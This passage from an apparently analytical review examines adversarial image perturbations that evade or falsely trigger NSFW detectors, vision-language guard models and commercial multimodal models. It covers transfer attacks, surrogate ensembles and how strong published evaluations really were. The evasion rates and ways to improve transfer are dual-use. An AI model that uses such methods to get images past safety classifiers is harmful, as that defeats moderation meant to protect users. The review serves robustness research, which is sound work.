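| Encoder in the simple detector | Explicit images flagged, unaltered | Explicit images flagged, altered | Harmless images wrongly flagged, unaltered |
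|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 99.4% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| Adversarially trained CLIP | 98.4% | 82.8% | 7.8% |

This is a large improvement, with about three extra false alarms per hundred harmless images. The attacker in the 82.8% result did not know which pictures were in the pool, so this was not a full-access test. An attacker who knew the pictures could steer an explicit image towards particular neutral neighbours. For LAION's detector, knowing the final step gave attackers an advantage of 28 percentage points.

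The researchers also combined the two detectors, flagging an image if either one did. They reported that the pair caught 91.0% of altered explicit images and called this a lower bound, because an altered image has to fool both detectors at once and cannot pass if either one withstands every perturbation within the budget. But 91.0% is a lower bound only if the separate attacks were as strong as possible, and the attack on LAION's detector was the encoder-only one. Under a full-access attack, that detector catches nothing, so the pair is guaranteed only to match the adversarially trained encoder alone, which catches at most 82.8%.

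Results also vary by image category. The same team tested whether the encoder could pick out pictures of guns among pictures of animals and ordinary objects. The encoder found 98.0% of the gun pictures before alteration and 92.4% afterwards. But these pictures came from ImageNet's training set, and the adversarial training also used ImageNet images, so new photographs of guns might be easier to attack.

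Good results against one kind of attack also may not carry over to others. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that researchers often tailor defences to specific attacks. Croce and colleagues partly addressed this by testing their encoder under a limit not used in its training, which restricted the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value. On one test of judging which of two pictures is more like a third, robust accuracy was 74.3% under the per-pixel limit and 66.1% under the total-length limit. On a second such test, the figures were only 19.0% and 6.0%. Adversarial training therefore makes attacks harder, but the size of the effect depends on the task.

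### How strong were the attacks on vision-language models?

Qu and colleagues reported an even better result without adversarial training. Their own detector, PerspectiveVision, is LLaVA fine-tuned on four-fifths of the UnsafeBench images. Each training example lists forbidden categories, and the correct answer is "safe" if the image belongs to none of them. The researchers shuffled and shortened the lists so that the model would learn to apply whatever policy it was given.

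They repeated the robustness experiment on 500 correctly classified images from the remaining fifth. PerspectiveVision averaged 95.2%, with 98.6% under random noise, 96.0% under FGSM, 92.6% under PGD and 93.6% under DeepFool. On a separate collection of AI-generated images, it averaged 91.2%. Unmodified LLaVA had averaged 72.5% on web images and 66.6% on AI-generated ones, so they concluded that fine-tuning significantly improves robustness.

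Fine-tuning probably moved the decisions further from the threshold. Random noise changed 5.5% of LLaVA's verdicts on web images but only 1.4% of PerspectiveVision's. It is doubtful whether the 95.2% figure reflects how the model would perform against a capable attacker.

There is direct evidence that the attacks missed perturbations that would have worked. PGD was far more effective than DeepFool against all five conventional detectors but less effective against both vision-language models. On web images, LLaVA kept 71.2% of its decisions under PGD but only 45.8% under DeepFool. Both methods had the same cap, so PGD failed to find a working perturbation within its reach for at least a quarter of the images. LLaVA's PGD score therefore overstates its robustness by at least 25 points, and DeepFool may have missed perturbations too.

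Part of the difficulty may be that the attack on LLaVA was indirect. PGD works directly on the score that decides a conventional detector's verdict, but on LLaVA it worked on the probability of a chosen reply. RoBERTa then classified the full reply to determine whether the attack had succeeded. A perturbation can make the word "unsafe" more likely without making it likely enough to appear in the reply.

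LLaVA also uses CLIP as its image encoder. The attacks on LAION's detector and on the simple detector show how easily a perturbation can shift the embeddings of an ordinary CLIP encoder, and an attack on LLaVA could target the same embeddings. This gives reason to doubt PerspectiveVision's robustness but doesn't disprove it, since nobody has reported such a test on PerspectiveVision.

Croce and colleagues ran three standard checks on whether the attacks in their image-similarity tests were strong enough. They enlarged the perturbation budget until robust accuracy reached zero, since a model that seems to withstand unlimited changes suggests a faulty attack. They increased the number of steps from 100 to 1,000, and robust accuracy stayed at 74.3%. They also tried an attack that uses no gradients, which fooled the model on no additional images. Qu and colleagues report no such checks for PerspectiveVision.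 More recent work on LLaVA, such as *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), also runs a combined attack because it is stronger than any single attack.

The 95.2% is best read as the share of decisions that survived these particular attacks at a small budget. It supports the claim that fine-tuned LLaVA is harder to fool with these methods than unmodified LLaVA, but it is weak evidence that a fine-tuned vision-language model can withstand someone who has its weights.

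### Newer guard models

Developers now release vision-language models made specifically for moderation, often called guard models. Meta fine-tuned one, Llama Guard 3 Vision, from an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. It is one of the few guard models whose developers published a pixel-perturbation test with the model. It can check a user's image-and-text prompt or a chatbot's written response to it.

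In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) ran PGD on the images in 100 harmful conversations. The table gives the share that the model wrongly passed as safe.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Prompts passed | Responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| 128/255 | 82% | 27% |
| 255/255 (no limit) | 82% | 27% |

The denominator includes conversations that the model already missed before the attack. Among those it had caught, the smallest perturbation got 49 of 79 prompts (62%) and 16 of 94 responses (17%) past it.

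The better result for responses is weak evidence about image moderation. Chi and colleagues attribute it to the model's reliance on the response text, which the image attack left unchanged. Harmful text in the prompts may also explain why 18% remained blocked even when the attacker could replace the image completely. Chi and colleagues say the model is not meant to be an image-safety classifier, so it is only loosely comparable to services such as SafeSearch.

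They describe their figures as a reasonable upper bound on the model's vulnerability in practice, because a real attacker would know less. The 70% may be too low as a measure of what full access allows. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the step size in the appendix is about three times the 8/255 budget. Every step would then push each pixel value to one end of its permitted range, so the search could never reach the values in between.

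Chi and colleagues did not test attacks that make safe conversations look unsafe, because they saw no useful purpose in them. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) disagrees, arguing that someone could post altered but harmless-looking pictures online so that people who later used them would have their requests blocked. If this happened often enough, users might lose trust in the service or switch off the guard model.

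The test covered four guard models: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. The images were everyday scenes that the models almost always rated safe before the attack. The attack moved each image's embedding towards those of many unsafe pictures and made the reply "unsafe" more likely. It ran for 20 times as many steps as the attacks in UnsafeBench.

Between 91.7% and 98.8% of the images triggered a false alarm when the cap was 8/255 and the attacker had prepared for the text prompts, depending on the model and the source of the images. With realistic requests that the attacker had not seen, the range was 70.4% to 80.6%. The attacker could also choose which violation the model reported. With a cap of 16/255, about 80% of harmless images led Llama Guard 3 Vision to report a violent crime when the attacker targeted that category, and the rate was similar for sex-related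 crimes.

The LLaVA-Guard result is relevant to PerspectiveVision because both are vision-language models fine-tuned to judge whether images are safe. With prepared prompts and a cap of 8/255, LLaVA-Guard gave false alarms on 96.7% of the altered images from one source. An older method that targets only the model's reply, as PGD did in UnsafeBench, caused them on 78.3%. These figures do not contradict the 95.2%, because the cap was three times larger and all the errors were false alarms. But they show that fine-tuning a vision-language model on safety data does not by itself make it robust at caps researchers commonly use.

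Processing the images before classification gave only modest protection. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, the false-alarm rate fell from 78.4% to 71.2% with JPEG compression, 67.0% with blurring, and 61.4% with averaging of neighbouring pixels. Shi and colleagues infer that the perturbation is not made up only of fine detail.

Some guard models, including Google's open image-moderation model ShieldGemma 2, have no published test of this kind. *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as robust and part of its training data as adversarial. The adversarial data are borderline pictures generated from prompts designed to make an earlier classifier err. Training on them raised the F1 score for violence from 82.3% to 85.0% and left the score for sexual content unchanged. The paper reports no attack on the pixels of an existing image, so the model's resistance to such attacks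 is unknown.

### What full access leaves open

Perturbations that defeat one detector in a full-access test can have almost no effect on other models. Shi and colleagues tested the images they had altered for each of four guard models on the other three. Between 75.6% and 85.9% of the images triggered a false alarm on the model they were made for, but only 0.7% to 3.7% did so on another. The researchers attribute this to the models' different image encoders.

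They had no reason to seek a higher transfer rate. In their scenario the attacker may be a rival company, which would not want the altered pictures to trigger its own guard model. A method designed to transfer might do better, and attacks that make unsafe images look safe might behave differently. But the gap is too wide to infer one number from the other. A robust accuracy of zero for the Stable Diffusion checker is compatible with a transfer rate to SafeSearch of 2% or 90%.

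## Experiments on transfer between architectures

No one appears to have published a table of transfer rates among the Stable Diffusion checker, Q16, NudeNet and LAION's detector, although anyone can download all four and run the test. The nearest substitute is Shi and colleagues' comparison of four guard models. They found very little transfer but tested only false alarms. In October 2026, another group, whose first author is also called Shi, reported large differences between types of open checker. Their test also sent queries to the target, so it does not isolate transfer.

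The closest full experiment is on a related task, telling AI-generated images from real photographs. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked seven detectors one at a time and tested each set of altered images on the other six.

### Seven detectors, four designs

The seven detectors fall into four families:

- Three use CLIP's image encoder. One adds a linear classifier to the embedding, and another also reads CLIP's intermediate layers. The developers of the third trained it on pictures that an image generator had reconstructed.
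- Two use ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The newer one, from 2023, modifies the older one to preserve more fine detail.
- One uses ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. Its developers also made the third CLIP detector and trained both in the same way.
- One judges patches of 9 by 9 pixels instead of the whole picture, using a modified ResNet-50.

Some of these detectors did badly on the test images before any attack. The older ResNet detector ranked the images slightly worse than chance, so the researchers retrained it and three others on a common dataset. They then ran the transfer tests on 1,000 photographs and 4,000 images from four open generators.

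Eddoubi and colleagues computed the perturbations with PGD, the many-step attack that Qu and colleagues used on NSFW detectors, at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. These budgets are about three, six and twelve times the cap in UnsafeBench. They decline to call the perturbations imperceptible, and say that the two larger budgets cause clearly measurable changes to the image.

RAID measures how much an attack weakens a detector by the drop in AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI-generated image a higher score than a randomly chosen photograph. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The paper reports the drop as a percentage of the starting value and calls this percentage the attack success rate. It isn't a transfer rate, because it doesn't count images. A near-perfect detector reduced to guessing has lost about 50%, and a loss of 100%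 means that every altered AI image scores below every altered photograph.

The attack also altered the photographs, pushing them towards "AI-generated", which makes the losses look worse than they would in moderation. Suppose a detector scores AI images at 0.8 and photographs at 0.2, and the attack moves every score by 0.35 in the wrong direction. The AI images fall to 0.45, the photographs rise to 0.55, and AUROC drops from 1 to 0. If the attacker alters only the AI images, the AI images still score above the photographs and AUROC stays at 1. A platform would then miss the AI images with a cut-off of 0.5 but catch them all with a cut-off of 0.4.

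### Transfer by family

This table groups the published results at 16/255 by family. It gives the loss of AUROC in per cent, and each range covers all detector pairs in that cell.

| Perturbation computed on | Tested on other CLIP detectors | Tested on ResNet detectors | Tested on ConvNeXt | Tested on patch detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A CLIP detector | 77.6–95.4 | 3.6–5.5 | 21.6–52.4 | 27.8–31.8 |
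| A ResNet detector | 2.2–41.4 | 93.3–99.3 | 65.9–90.8 | 56.5–59.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 3.4–26.9 | 3.6–7.7 | | 34.5 |
| Patch detector | 0.6–18.5 | 4.2–7.6 | 5.9 | |
| All detectors except the target | 86.5–97.6 | 73.5–87.0 | 78.2 | 54.7 |

Every detector lost at least 93.7% at this perturbation budget when the attacker had full access to it. Perturbations computed on one CLIP detector did nearly as much damage to the other CLIP detectors but almost none to the ResNet ones. Those computed on ConvNeXt caused losses of at most 34.5% in the other detectors, and those computed on the patch detector caused losses of at most 18.5%. For each of the seven surrogates, at least one target lost 7.5% or less.

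The choice of surrogate mattered far more than the size of the perturbation. A larger budget hardly improved transfer from CLIP to ResNet. The ResNet detectors lost at most 4.4% at 8/255 and at most 8.5% at 32/255. Within the CLIP family, the other detectors lost between 73.3% and 96.2% even at the smallest budget.

Shared training data cannot explain the CLIP result. The researchers retrained the linear CLIP detector and the older ResNet detector on the same images, yet perturbations transferred between them caused losses of only 5.5% in one direction and 7.3% in the other. Similarly, for the two detectors with the same developers, perturbations computed on the CLIP version caused a loss of 46.3% on the ConvNeXt version, but losses of 91.6% and 95.4% on the other groups' CLIP detectors.

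The CLIP detectors share a trained encoder as well as a design, so "architecture" is a slightly misleading word for what they have in common. RAID therefore does not contradict Li and colleagues, who found that perturbations transferred poorly between models with the same architecture but different kinds of training. The two ResNet detectors have similar designs and the same training images, so the experiment cannot show which of these caused the strong transfer between them.

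The CLIP detector that reads intermediate layers lost more than the other two CLIP detectors under every perturbation computed outside the CLIP family, including 41.4% under one from the newer ResNet detector. Intermediate layers may retain more of the fine detail that convolutional detectors use. If so, a moderation company's choice of layers could expose it to attacks made with surrogates from other families, even if it uses a standard encoder.

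Transfer between some detectors also differed greatly by direction. Perturbations from the newer ResNet detector reduced ConvNeXt's performance by 90.8%, but those from ConvNeXt reduced that ResNet detector's performance by only 7.7%. Gradient alignment alone cannot explain this difference, since the cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions. The target's sensitivity and the surrogate's curvature may also have contributed. A low transfer rate from detector A to detector B therefore does not mean that attacks from B to A will fail.

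### Attacking six detectors to fool the seventh

For the last row of the table, the researchers ran a different test, computing one perturbation on six detectors together and trying it on the detector they had left out. Every target lost at least 54.7%, regardless of its family. On average, the detectors lost 9.8% to 15.9% under random noise with the same caps, depending on the budget, compared with 64.8% to 86.8% under the computed perturbations.

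The ensemble usually did not beat the best single surrogate, and at 16/255 it did so for only one of the seven targets. The older ResNet detector lost 73.5% under the ensemble attack but 99.3% when the newer ResNet detector was the only surrogate. With an ensemble, though, the attacker does not need to know which surrogate resembles the target. *TransferBench*, a benchmark for attacks of this kind, criticises earlier evaluations for ignoring how the choice of surrogates affects the result.

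For five of the seven targets, the ensemble still contained a closely related model, so those results are poor evidence about a checker of unknown design. ConvNeXt and the patch detector, which lost 78.2% and 54.7%, had no closely related model in the ensemble, although both are convolutional networks like the ResNet detectors.

Transfer also depends on the attack method. A method designed for transfer from several surrogates raised the average loss at 8/255 from 70.6% to 85.7%, and the older ResNet detector's loss from 53.8% to 93.7%. At 32/255, the two methods were about equal on average. A low transfer rate may therefore be due to a weak attack rather than a resistant target.

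JPEG compression weakened the perturbations, especially against CLIP detectors. At 16/255, the ensemble attack reduced these detectors' performance by 86.5% to 97.6% without compression and by 45.2% to 67.2% with it. At 8/255, the reduction with compression was 21.4% to 49.3%. The figures with compression include any reduction that compression alone causes. The researchers had not designed the perturbations to survive processing, so an attacker who did might preserve more of their effect.

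### Detectors outside the experiment

Eddoubi and colleagues then attacked all seven detectors together and tested the images on nine others. They built four of these by training linear classifiers on existing image encoders. At 16/255, these four lost between 12.6% and 27.7%. For three of them, the loss was within the range that random noise caused on the original seven. The noise control did not cover the new detectors, so random noise alone might have caused most of their losses.

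Of the other five, which came from independent research groups, three lost between 20.0% and 24.9%. The remaining two, DDA and OmniAID, lost 62.9% and 81.1%, and ranked images much worse than chance afterwards. The researchers do not explain the difference. Overall, seven of the nine new detectors lost no more than 27.7%, whereas the ensemble's own members had lost at least 54.7% when held out.

An appendix reports a small test of two commercial services that detect AI-generated images, Sightengine and Hive. The test used 50 photographs and 50 AI-generated images, with each AI image in an original and an altered version. Both services labelled all the photographs correctly. Sightengine recognised 33 of the 50 AI images before alteration and none afterwards. Hive recognised 30 before and 22 afterwards.

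Before alteration, Sightengine missed 17 of the AI images and Hive missed 20, so those cannot count as transfers. Sightengine missed all 33 images it had previously caught once they were altered, a transfer rate of 100%. Hive missed at least 8 of the 30 it had caught, or 27%. Hive's true rate is higher if it also caught some altered images whose originals it had missed.

Chance cannot explain the Sightengine result, even with so few images. However, the appendix doesn't test whether random noise alone would have had the same effect, and it might have hidden the traces that the service looks for. The paper also includes one picture altered using only the newer ResNet detector. It was a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread online in 2023, and the alteration changed Sightengine's verdict from "fake" with 70% confidence to "real" with 91%.

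Images from the same attack flipped very different shares of the two services' correct verdicts. A high transfer rate on one commercial service is therefore weak evidence of a high rate on another, even when both do the same job.

### From generator traces to nudity

RAID's detectors have to rely on low-level traces of the image generator, whereas NSFW detectors look for content such as nudity or violence. The researchers used a dataset that pairs each photograph with AI images generated from its caption and matches their file format and compression, so a picture's subject is little help in identifying where it came from. They cropped the images instead of resizing them because resizing can distort the generator's traces. By contrast, the content that a nudity detector judges is often recognisable even in a thumbnail.

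The team also excluded NSFW images and used only photographs that LAION's metadata marks as safe.

These differences could bias the results between families in either direction. Two detectors of generated images may pick up different traces of the same generator, and a perturbation that hides one trace may not hide the other. Two nudity detectors must both respond to naked bodies, so transfer between them could be stronger than in RAID. But traces made of fine pixel patterns may be unusually easy to disrupt, in which case RAID would overstate transfer between nudity detectors.

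The result within the CLIP family should carry over better. Q16, LAION's detector and the Stable Diffusion checker all use the output or inner layers of the same kind of encoder, and a perturbation that distorts these will alter the input to any classifier built on them, whatever it is meant to detect.

RAID's three CLIP detectors all perform the same task, so a perturbation that fools one is likely to shift the others' outputs in the same direction. RAID is therefore useful evidence for transfer between LAION's detector and the Stable Diffusion checker, but weaker evidence for transfer involving Q16, which has a different task. ResNet detectors lost little accuracy to perturbations computed on CLIP detectors, which suggests that perturbations computed on the open CLIP-based detectors would usually fail against NudeNet.

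By the same reasoning, if a company's closed checker uses a standard CLIP encoder, an attacker with an open CLIP detector may do nearly as well as one with full access to the checker. The same attack may have almost no effect if the checker uses an unrelated encoder.

### When data and class balance differ too

A commercial checker probably differs from an open detector in its training data as well as its architecture. Some of the researchers who later audited Amazon, Google and OpenAI had this problem when they tried to test large companies' models through their APIs. They needed to train a surrogate model but knew nothing about the companies' training data.

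In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) recreated the transfer problem with models they had trained themselves. The models had to tell bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, or men from women. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 images through Bing and 10,000 through Google. They trained three convolutional networks, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11, on each collection, and varied the class balance from an even split to 20/80. This gave 72 models, and they tested attacks between every pair within a task.

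Architecture had the clearest effect. The attacks worked best when the surrogate and target had the same architecture, even if their data or class balance differed. The researchers describe the attacks as "almost unsuccessful" when the architectures differed, even though they allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.3, thirty times the cap in UnsafeBench. No architecture was the best surrogate overall.

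These tasks, like moderation, depend on what a picture shows, not on traces of its origin. The poor transfer between architectures therefore suggests that RAID's low transfer figures between families are not due only to its unusual task. However, six of the seven computed attacks were not designed for transfer, and the one that was, TIFGSM, outperformed the others in most cases.

Simple edits, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square, did better than computed perturbations in 24% of the comparisons for the bicycle and pet tasks and 30% for men and women. Most of these cases involved different architectures. The later audit by Alecci and colleagues drew on this work and used ordinary image edits instead of computing perturbations.

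Attacks also transferred better on harder tasks. The models separated bicycles from motorbikes almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.96 to 0.99, and attacks on this task transferred poorly. On the task of separating men from women, where F1 scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, TIFGSM fooled the target with nearly every image in four of the eight combinations of matched and mismatched conditions. The open detectors in UnsafeBench scored only 0.62 to 0.79 on sexual images, so by this pattern they would be easy targets. But the pattern is based on only three tasks and could reflect something other than difficulty.

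Class balance affected which errors were easy to cause. When the target model was trained on a 20/80 split, TIFGSM reliably made rare-class images pass as the common class, but the reverse was extremely hard. The researchers showed this in detail only for men and women. If a moderation company trains on many more safe images than unsafe ones, evasion would be easy, while false alarms would be hard to cause. The low transfer between guard models may then understate how well evasion transfers, because Shi and colleagues tested only false alarms. But training sets vary, and Q16 was trained on more inappropriate images than acceptable ones.

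The evidence on data source is weaker. The researchers compared attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. The data are mismatched in both directions, so the comparison does not test whether matching them matters. They also report a statistically significant difference for cats and dogs, even though they say the two sets of results nearly overlap on that task. Their conclusion that the choice of data can affect transfer is plausible, but the experiment does not show by how much.

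### A case of strong transfer

Attacks can transfer between different architectures. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) applied a similar design to five detectors of manipulated faces, with perturbations capped at 9/255. PGD made the detectors misclassify 99.6% of images when the attacker had full access to the target detector, and 89.8% when the perturbation was made using a different detector.

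All five detectors were trained on the same collection of face videos, so they may rely on the same clues. The researchers also note that deepfake detectors depend on subtle artefacts that perturbations easily disrupt. RAID's detectors depend on such artefacts too. These results are therefore more comparable to the strong transfer between RAID's two ResNet detectors than to an attack on a moderation service with private training data.

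The detectors were also tested on faces from a second collection, where PGD caused errors on 66.7% of the images when surrogate and target differed. The surrogates and targets had all been trained on the first collection, so this result doesn't show that the attack transfers between detectors trained on different data. The figure also includes images that the detectors would have misclassified without an attack, and they were already less accurate on the new faces.

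### Adversarial training against transferred attacks

A company might try to block transferred perturbations by training its model on altered images. In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) added nine such training methods to the earlier design and ran about 130,000 evaluations. They measured how much each method reduced an attack's success rate, as a share of the original rate. A fall from 60% to 15%, for example, is a 75% reduction.

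The best method overall created new altered images throughout training and gradually made the changes larger. On the bicycle task, it reduced the success rate of strong attacks by up to 96.7%. Most methods barely affected accuracy on unaltered images. The benefit was greatest when the surrogate and target shared an architecture, which was also when attacks had been most dangerous.

In 20.5% of the evaluations, however, adversarial training made the target easier to fool. In these failures, the attack's success rate rose by an average of 36% relative to its original value. Failures against strong attacks were rare and small, and 73% of all failures involved attacks that had originally worked on fewer than one image in five. For such a weak attack, a rise from 4% to 6% counts as a 50% deterioration but means only two more fooled images in every hundred.

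Marchiori and colleagues report that 32% of the failures occurred when the surrogate and target differed in architecture and class balance but shared a data source, and another 29% when they differed in all three. These are shares of all failures, not failure rates, and the two conditions together contain half of all surrogate–target pairs. Per pair, adversarial training backfired about twice as often when the architectures differed as when they matched.

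Adversarial training made deepfake detectors harder to fool on one image collection but not on another. Serrano and colleagues trained detectors on images altered with three attacks and five surrogates. On the original face collection, the average success rate of attacks made using a different detector fell from 68.7% to 6.2%. On the second collection, it went from 55.8% to 57.0%. A moderation company that tests adversarial training only on images like those it trained on could therefore greatly overestimate how well the training protects against attacks on other uploads.

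## Using several surrogates at once

RAID's ensembles combined six detectors, so the attacker did not have to guess which one resembled the target. Other experiments used up to 64 surrogates, and some tested commercial models.

### The ensemble objective

With T surrogates f₁ to f_T, the attacker looks for the altered image x that minimises

(1/T) · [L(f₁(x), y) + … + L(f_T(x), y)]

while keeping every pixel value within ε of the original. Here y is the answer the attacker wants, such as "safe", so a low loss means success. All the surrogates share one image and one perturbation budget.

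*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats transfer to new models as a generalisation problem. The attacker fits an image to the surrogates and hopes that it works on other models, much as a developer fits a model to example images and hopes that it works on new ones. The surrogates serve as training data, so a perturbation that fools only them has overfitted.

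The first-order formula shows why more surrogates should help. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a part common to all models, of length 1, and a part of its own, of length 3, which is at right angles to the common part and to every other model's own part. The cosine between one surrogate's gradient and the target's is then 0.1. Averaging the gradients of T surrogates keeps the common part and shrinks the combined length of the other parts to 3/√T. The cosine between the average and the target's gradient is 0.22 with 9 surrogates and 0.30 with 64. It can never exceed 0.32, because the surrogates' gradients contain nothing of the target's own part.

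Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, derive a rate for the improvement. Let x̂ be the best image for the T surrogates and x* the best image for the whole population of models, judged by average loss. If the surrogates are independent draws from that population, then for large T

average loss of x̂ − average loss of x* ∝ 1/T

Doubling the number of surrogates halves the gap, so a gap of 0.4 with 100 surrogates should fall to about 0.2 with 200. Applying this to a closed checker means assuming that the checker belongs to the same population as the surrogates. Even then, x* may fail on that checker because it is only the best image on average, and with a small budget it may fail on most models.

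The surrogates in the experiments were public models trained on ImageNet, not independent draws, so Liu and colleagues call the theorem only "a sign of convergence". Their proof also assumes that the gradient is zero at the best image, which may not hold if that image lies at the edge of the budget. For the usual classification loss, the paper puts the gap at about D/(2T), where D is the number of pixel values and T is the number of surrogates. With 64 surrogates and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the gap would be 1,176, but the losses in the experiments lie between 0 and 10, so the formula can only apply to ensembles far larger than any in the paper.

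### From one surrogate to 64

The experiments stand on their own. Liu and colleagues collected 64 image classifiers and drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. They altered 100 ordinary photographs to make seven other classifiers see a cat, a car, a ship, a deer or a bird, with a cap of 8/255 on each pixel value. The success rate was the share of altered photographs that received the chosen label, and it rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of T:

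success rate = C + α · log T

For a given label, the slope α depended on the target's architecture, while C varied with nearly everything else. The fitted lines typically differ from the measurements by five or six percentage points. Small ensembles gave erratic results because the results depended heavily on which models were included.

Suppose one surrogate gives a success rate of 20% and each doubling of the number of surrogates adds 8 points. Going from 1 to 64 surrogates takes six doublings, so the rate rises to 20 + 6 × 8 = 68%. The first three doublings add 24 points and require seven extra surrogates, while the last three add another 24 points and require 56 more.

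The line has to flatten eventually, since it would otherwise pass 100% beyond 1,024 surrogates. It may flatten much earlier if the added models resemble those already in the ensemble, or if the target has weaknesses that none of them share. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* that success rose quickly as their pool grew from 4 to 20 models, then more slowly up to 40. They counted any wrong label as a success and allowed changes of up to 16/255. In their basic test, images made with 4 surrogates fooled eight targets 72.6% of the time on average, and images made with 20 did so 93.2% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

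Large ensembles need a lot of computing, but attackers can reduce this by using only a few models at a time. Yang and colleagues kept changing which 4 of their 20 models they used, and the success rate was still 88.4%. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) also selects a few CLIP encoders at a time from a large pool.

A more basic difficulty is that the surrogates' gradients conflict. Yang and colleagues measured average cosines of about 0.006 between them, so they were nearly at right angles. The average of 64 equally long gradients at right angles to each other is one-eighth as long as each one. Liu and colleagues found that the averaged gradient shrank towards zero in large ensembles, which stalled a standard attack. The straight line appeared only with methods that counteract the conflict, such as Chen and colleagues' method, which searches for an image close to a low point of every surrogate's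 loss.

Attacks made with larger ensembles also worked better against defended models. Liu and colleagues report gains, apparently in percentage points, of more than 20 against adversarially trained classifiers, more than 30 against DiffPure and more than 70 against another denoising defence. All the surrogates were undefended classifiers.

Liu and colleagues also ran a test in which any wrong label counted as a success. They had to lower the cap on pixel changes to 2/255, slightly below UnsafeBench's, because larger changes would have pushed success to 100% and hidden the trend. This suggests that large ensembles could be dangerous even with very small changes, at least when the surrogates and targets were all trained on ImageNet.

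### Making commercial models see a different object

Liu and colleagues then replaced the classifiers with 12 open image encoders, nearly all of them versions of CLIP. They altered each photograph to move its embedding in all 12 encoders closer to that of a picture of the chosen object. They asked commercial vision-language models to describe the altered photographs and used a GPT model to judge whether each description mentioned the object. The table gives the success rates on GPT-4o.

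| Object | Cap of 8/255 | Cap of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58% | 99% |
| Car | 22% | 52% |
| Ship | 57% | 91% |
| Deer | 40% | 89% |
| Bird | 56% | 97% |

The paper's figure of over 90% on GPT-4o therefore holds for only three of the five objects, and only at a cap about six times that of UnsafeBench. Under a stricter count that excluded images whose descriptions mentioned noise or editing, success at 8/255 was above 30% for most objects. The test has no noise control but hardly needs one, because random noise is very unlikely to produce a description of a ship.

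These results are impressive, but the task was to change which object the model saw, not to get a forbidden image past a safety check. A description of "a cat next to a naked man" would count as a success here, but a moderation system would still block the picture. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) notes that models' descriptions of such images can indeed include both the attacker's object and details of the original.

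These figures are more relevant to omni-moderation than to SafeSearch or Rekognition, because OpenAI built omni-moderation on GPT-4o. But the experiment did not include omni-moderation, and OpenAI trained it to score categories of harm.

Newer commercial models have the same weakness. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them in August 2026, using 1,000 image pairs on each. The attack used five surrogates, three of them CLIP encoders, and changed each pixel value by at most 16/255. It succeeded 56% to 61% of the time on three versions of GPT-5.6, 76% on Claude Opus 5 and 81% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

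In this test, the target model described both the altered photograph and the picture it was supposed to resemble. GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of 0.5 or more counted as success. The success rate depends heavily on that threshold. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that, at a threshold of 0.8, its own method succeeded on 54.3% of images with GPT-4o but only 17.7% with GPT-5.4.

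The attack method can matter more than the number of surrogates. Jia and colleagues compared their new attack with several older ones, using the same five surrogates and the same cap. Against six slightly older commercial models, the weakest older attack had an average success rate of 0.1%, and the new one 75.0%. A published failure to fool a closed model may therefore become outdated when a better attack appears, even if it uses the same surrogates.

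Part of the 75.0% may be due to tuning, because Jia and colleagues chose some of the attack's settings by checking which worked best on those same six models. An attacker without access to the target could not do this. The average was 66.7% on the five models from August, which were not used for tuning, though those models may also be harder to fool.

Ordinary image processing gave little protection. In a smaller test on the six older models, JPEG compression reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%. The most effective defence, a learned clean-up model, reduced it to 58.7%. JPEG compression weakened RAID's perturbations much more, perhaps because they targeted traces in the fine detail instead of the picture's content.

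### How many surrogates are really independent?

Seven recent attacks compared in *One Attack to Fool Them All* use the same CLIP encoder as a surrogate, and five of them share two more surrogates. The open NSFW detectors Q16, LAION's detector and the Stable Diffusion checker are also all built on CLIP, so an ensemble of the three contains fewer than three independent surrogates.

A standard formula for averages of correlated quantities gives a rough idea of how many. In the earlier gradient example, each surrogate had a part of its own that was unrelated to the others. Suppose instead that these parts have an average correlation of ρ. The effective number of surrogates is then

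T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

The effective number of surrogates equals T if ρ is 0, and 1 if ρ is 1. There seems to be no published measurement of ρ for the NSFW detectors. With an invented value of 0.8, the three CLIP-based detectors would count as 3/2.6, or about 1.15 surrogates. Under the invented log law above, attacks would succeed 33% of the time with three independent surrogates and 22% of the time with 1.15. Adding the older NudeNet classifier would raise the effective number to about 1.8 if it were uncorrelated with the others. NudeNet would then add more than the second and third CLIP-based detectors combined.

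The true value could be lower than 0.8. Q16 detects morally objectionable images rather than nudity, and the detectors may use different versions of CLIP, which can differ in the size of the square patches they divide a picture into. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found that attacks transferred worst between encoders with different patch sizes, and that a few surrogates chosen to complement each other gave clear gains. Knowing that two detectors are built on CLIP therefore gives only a rough idea of how much they have in common.

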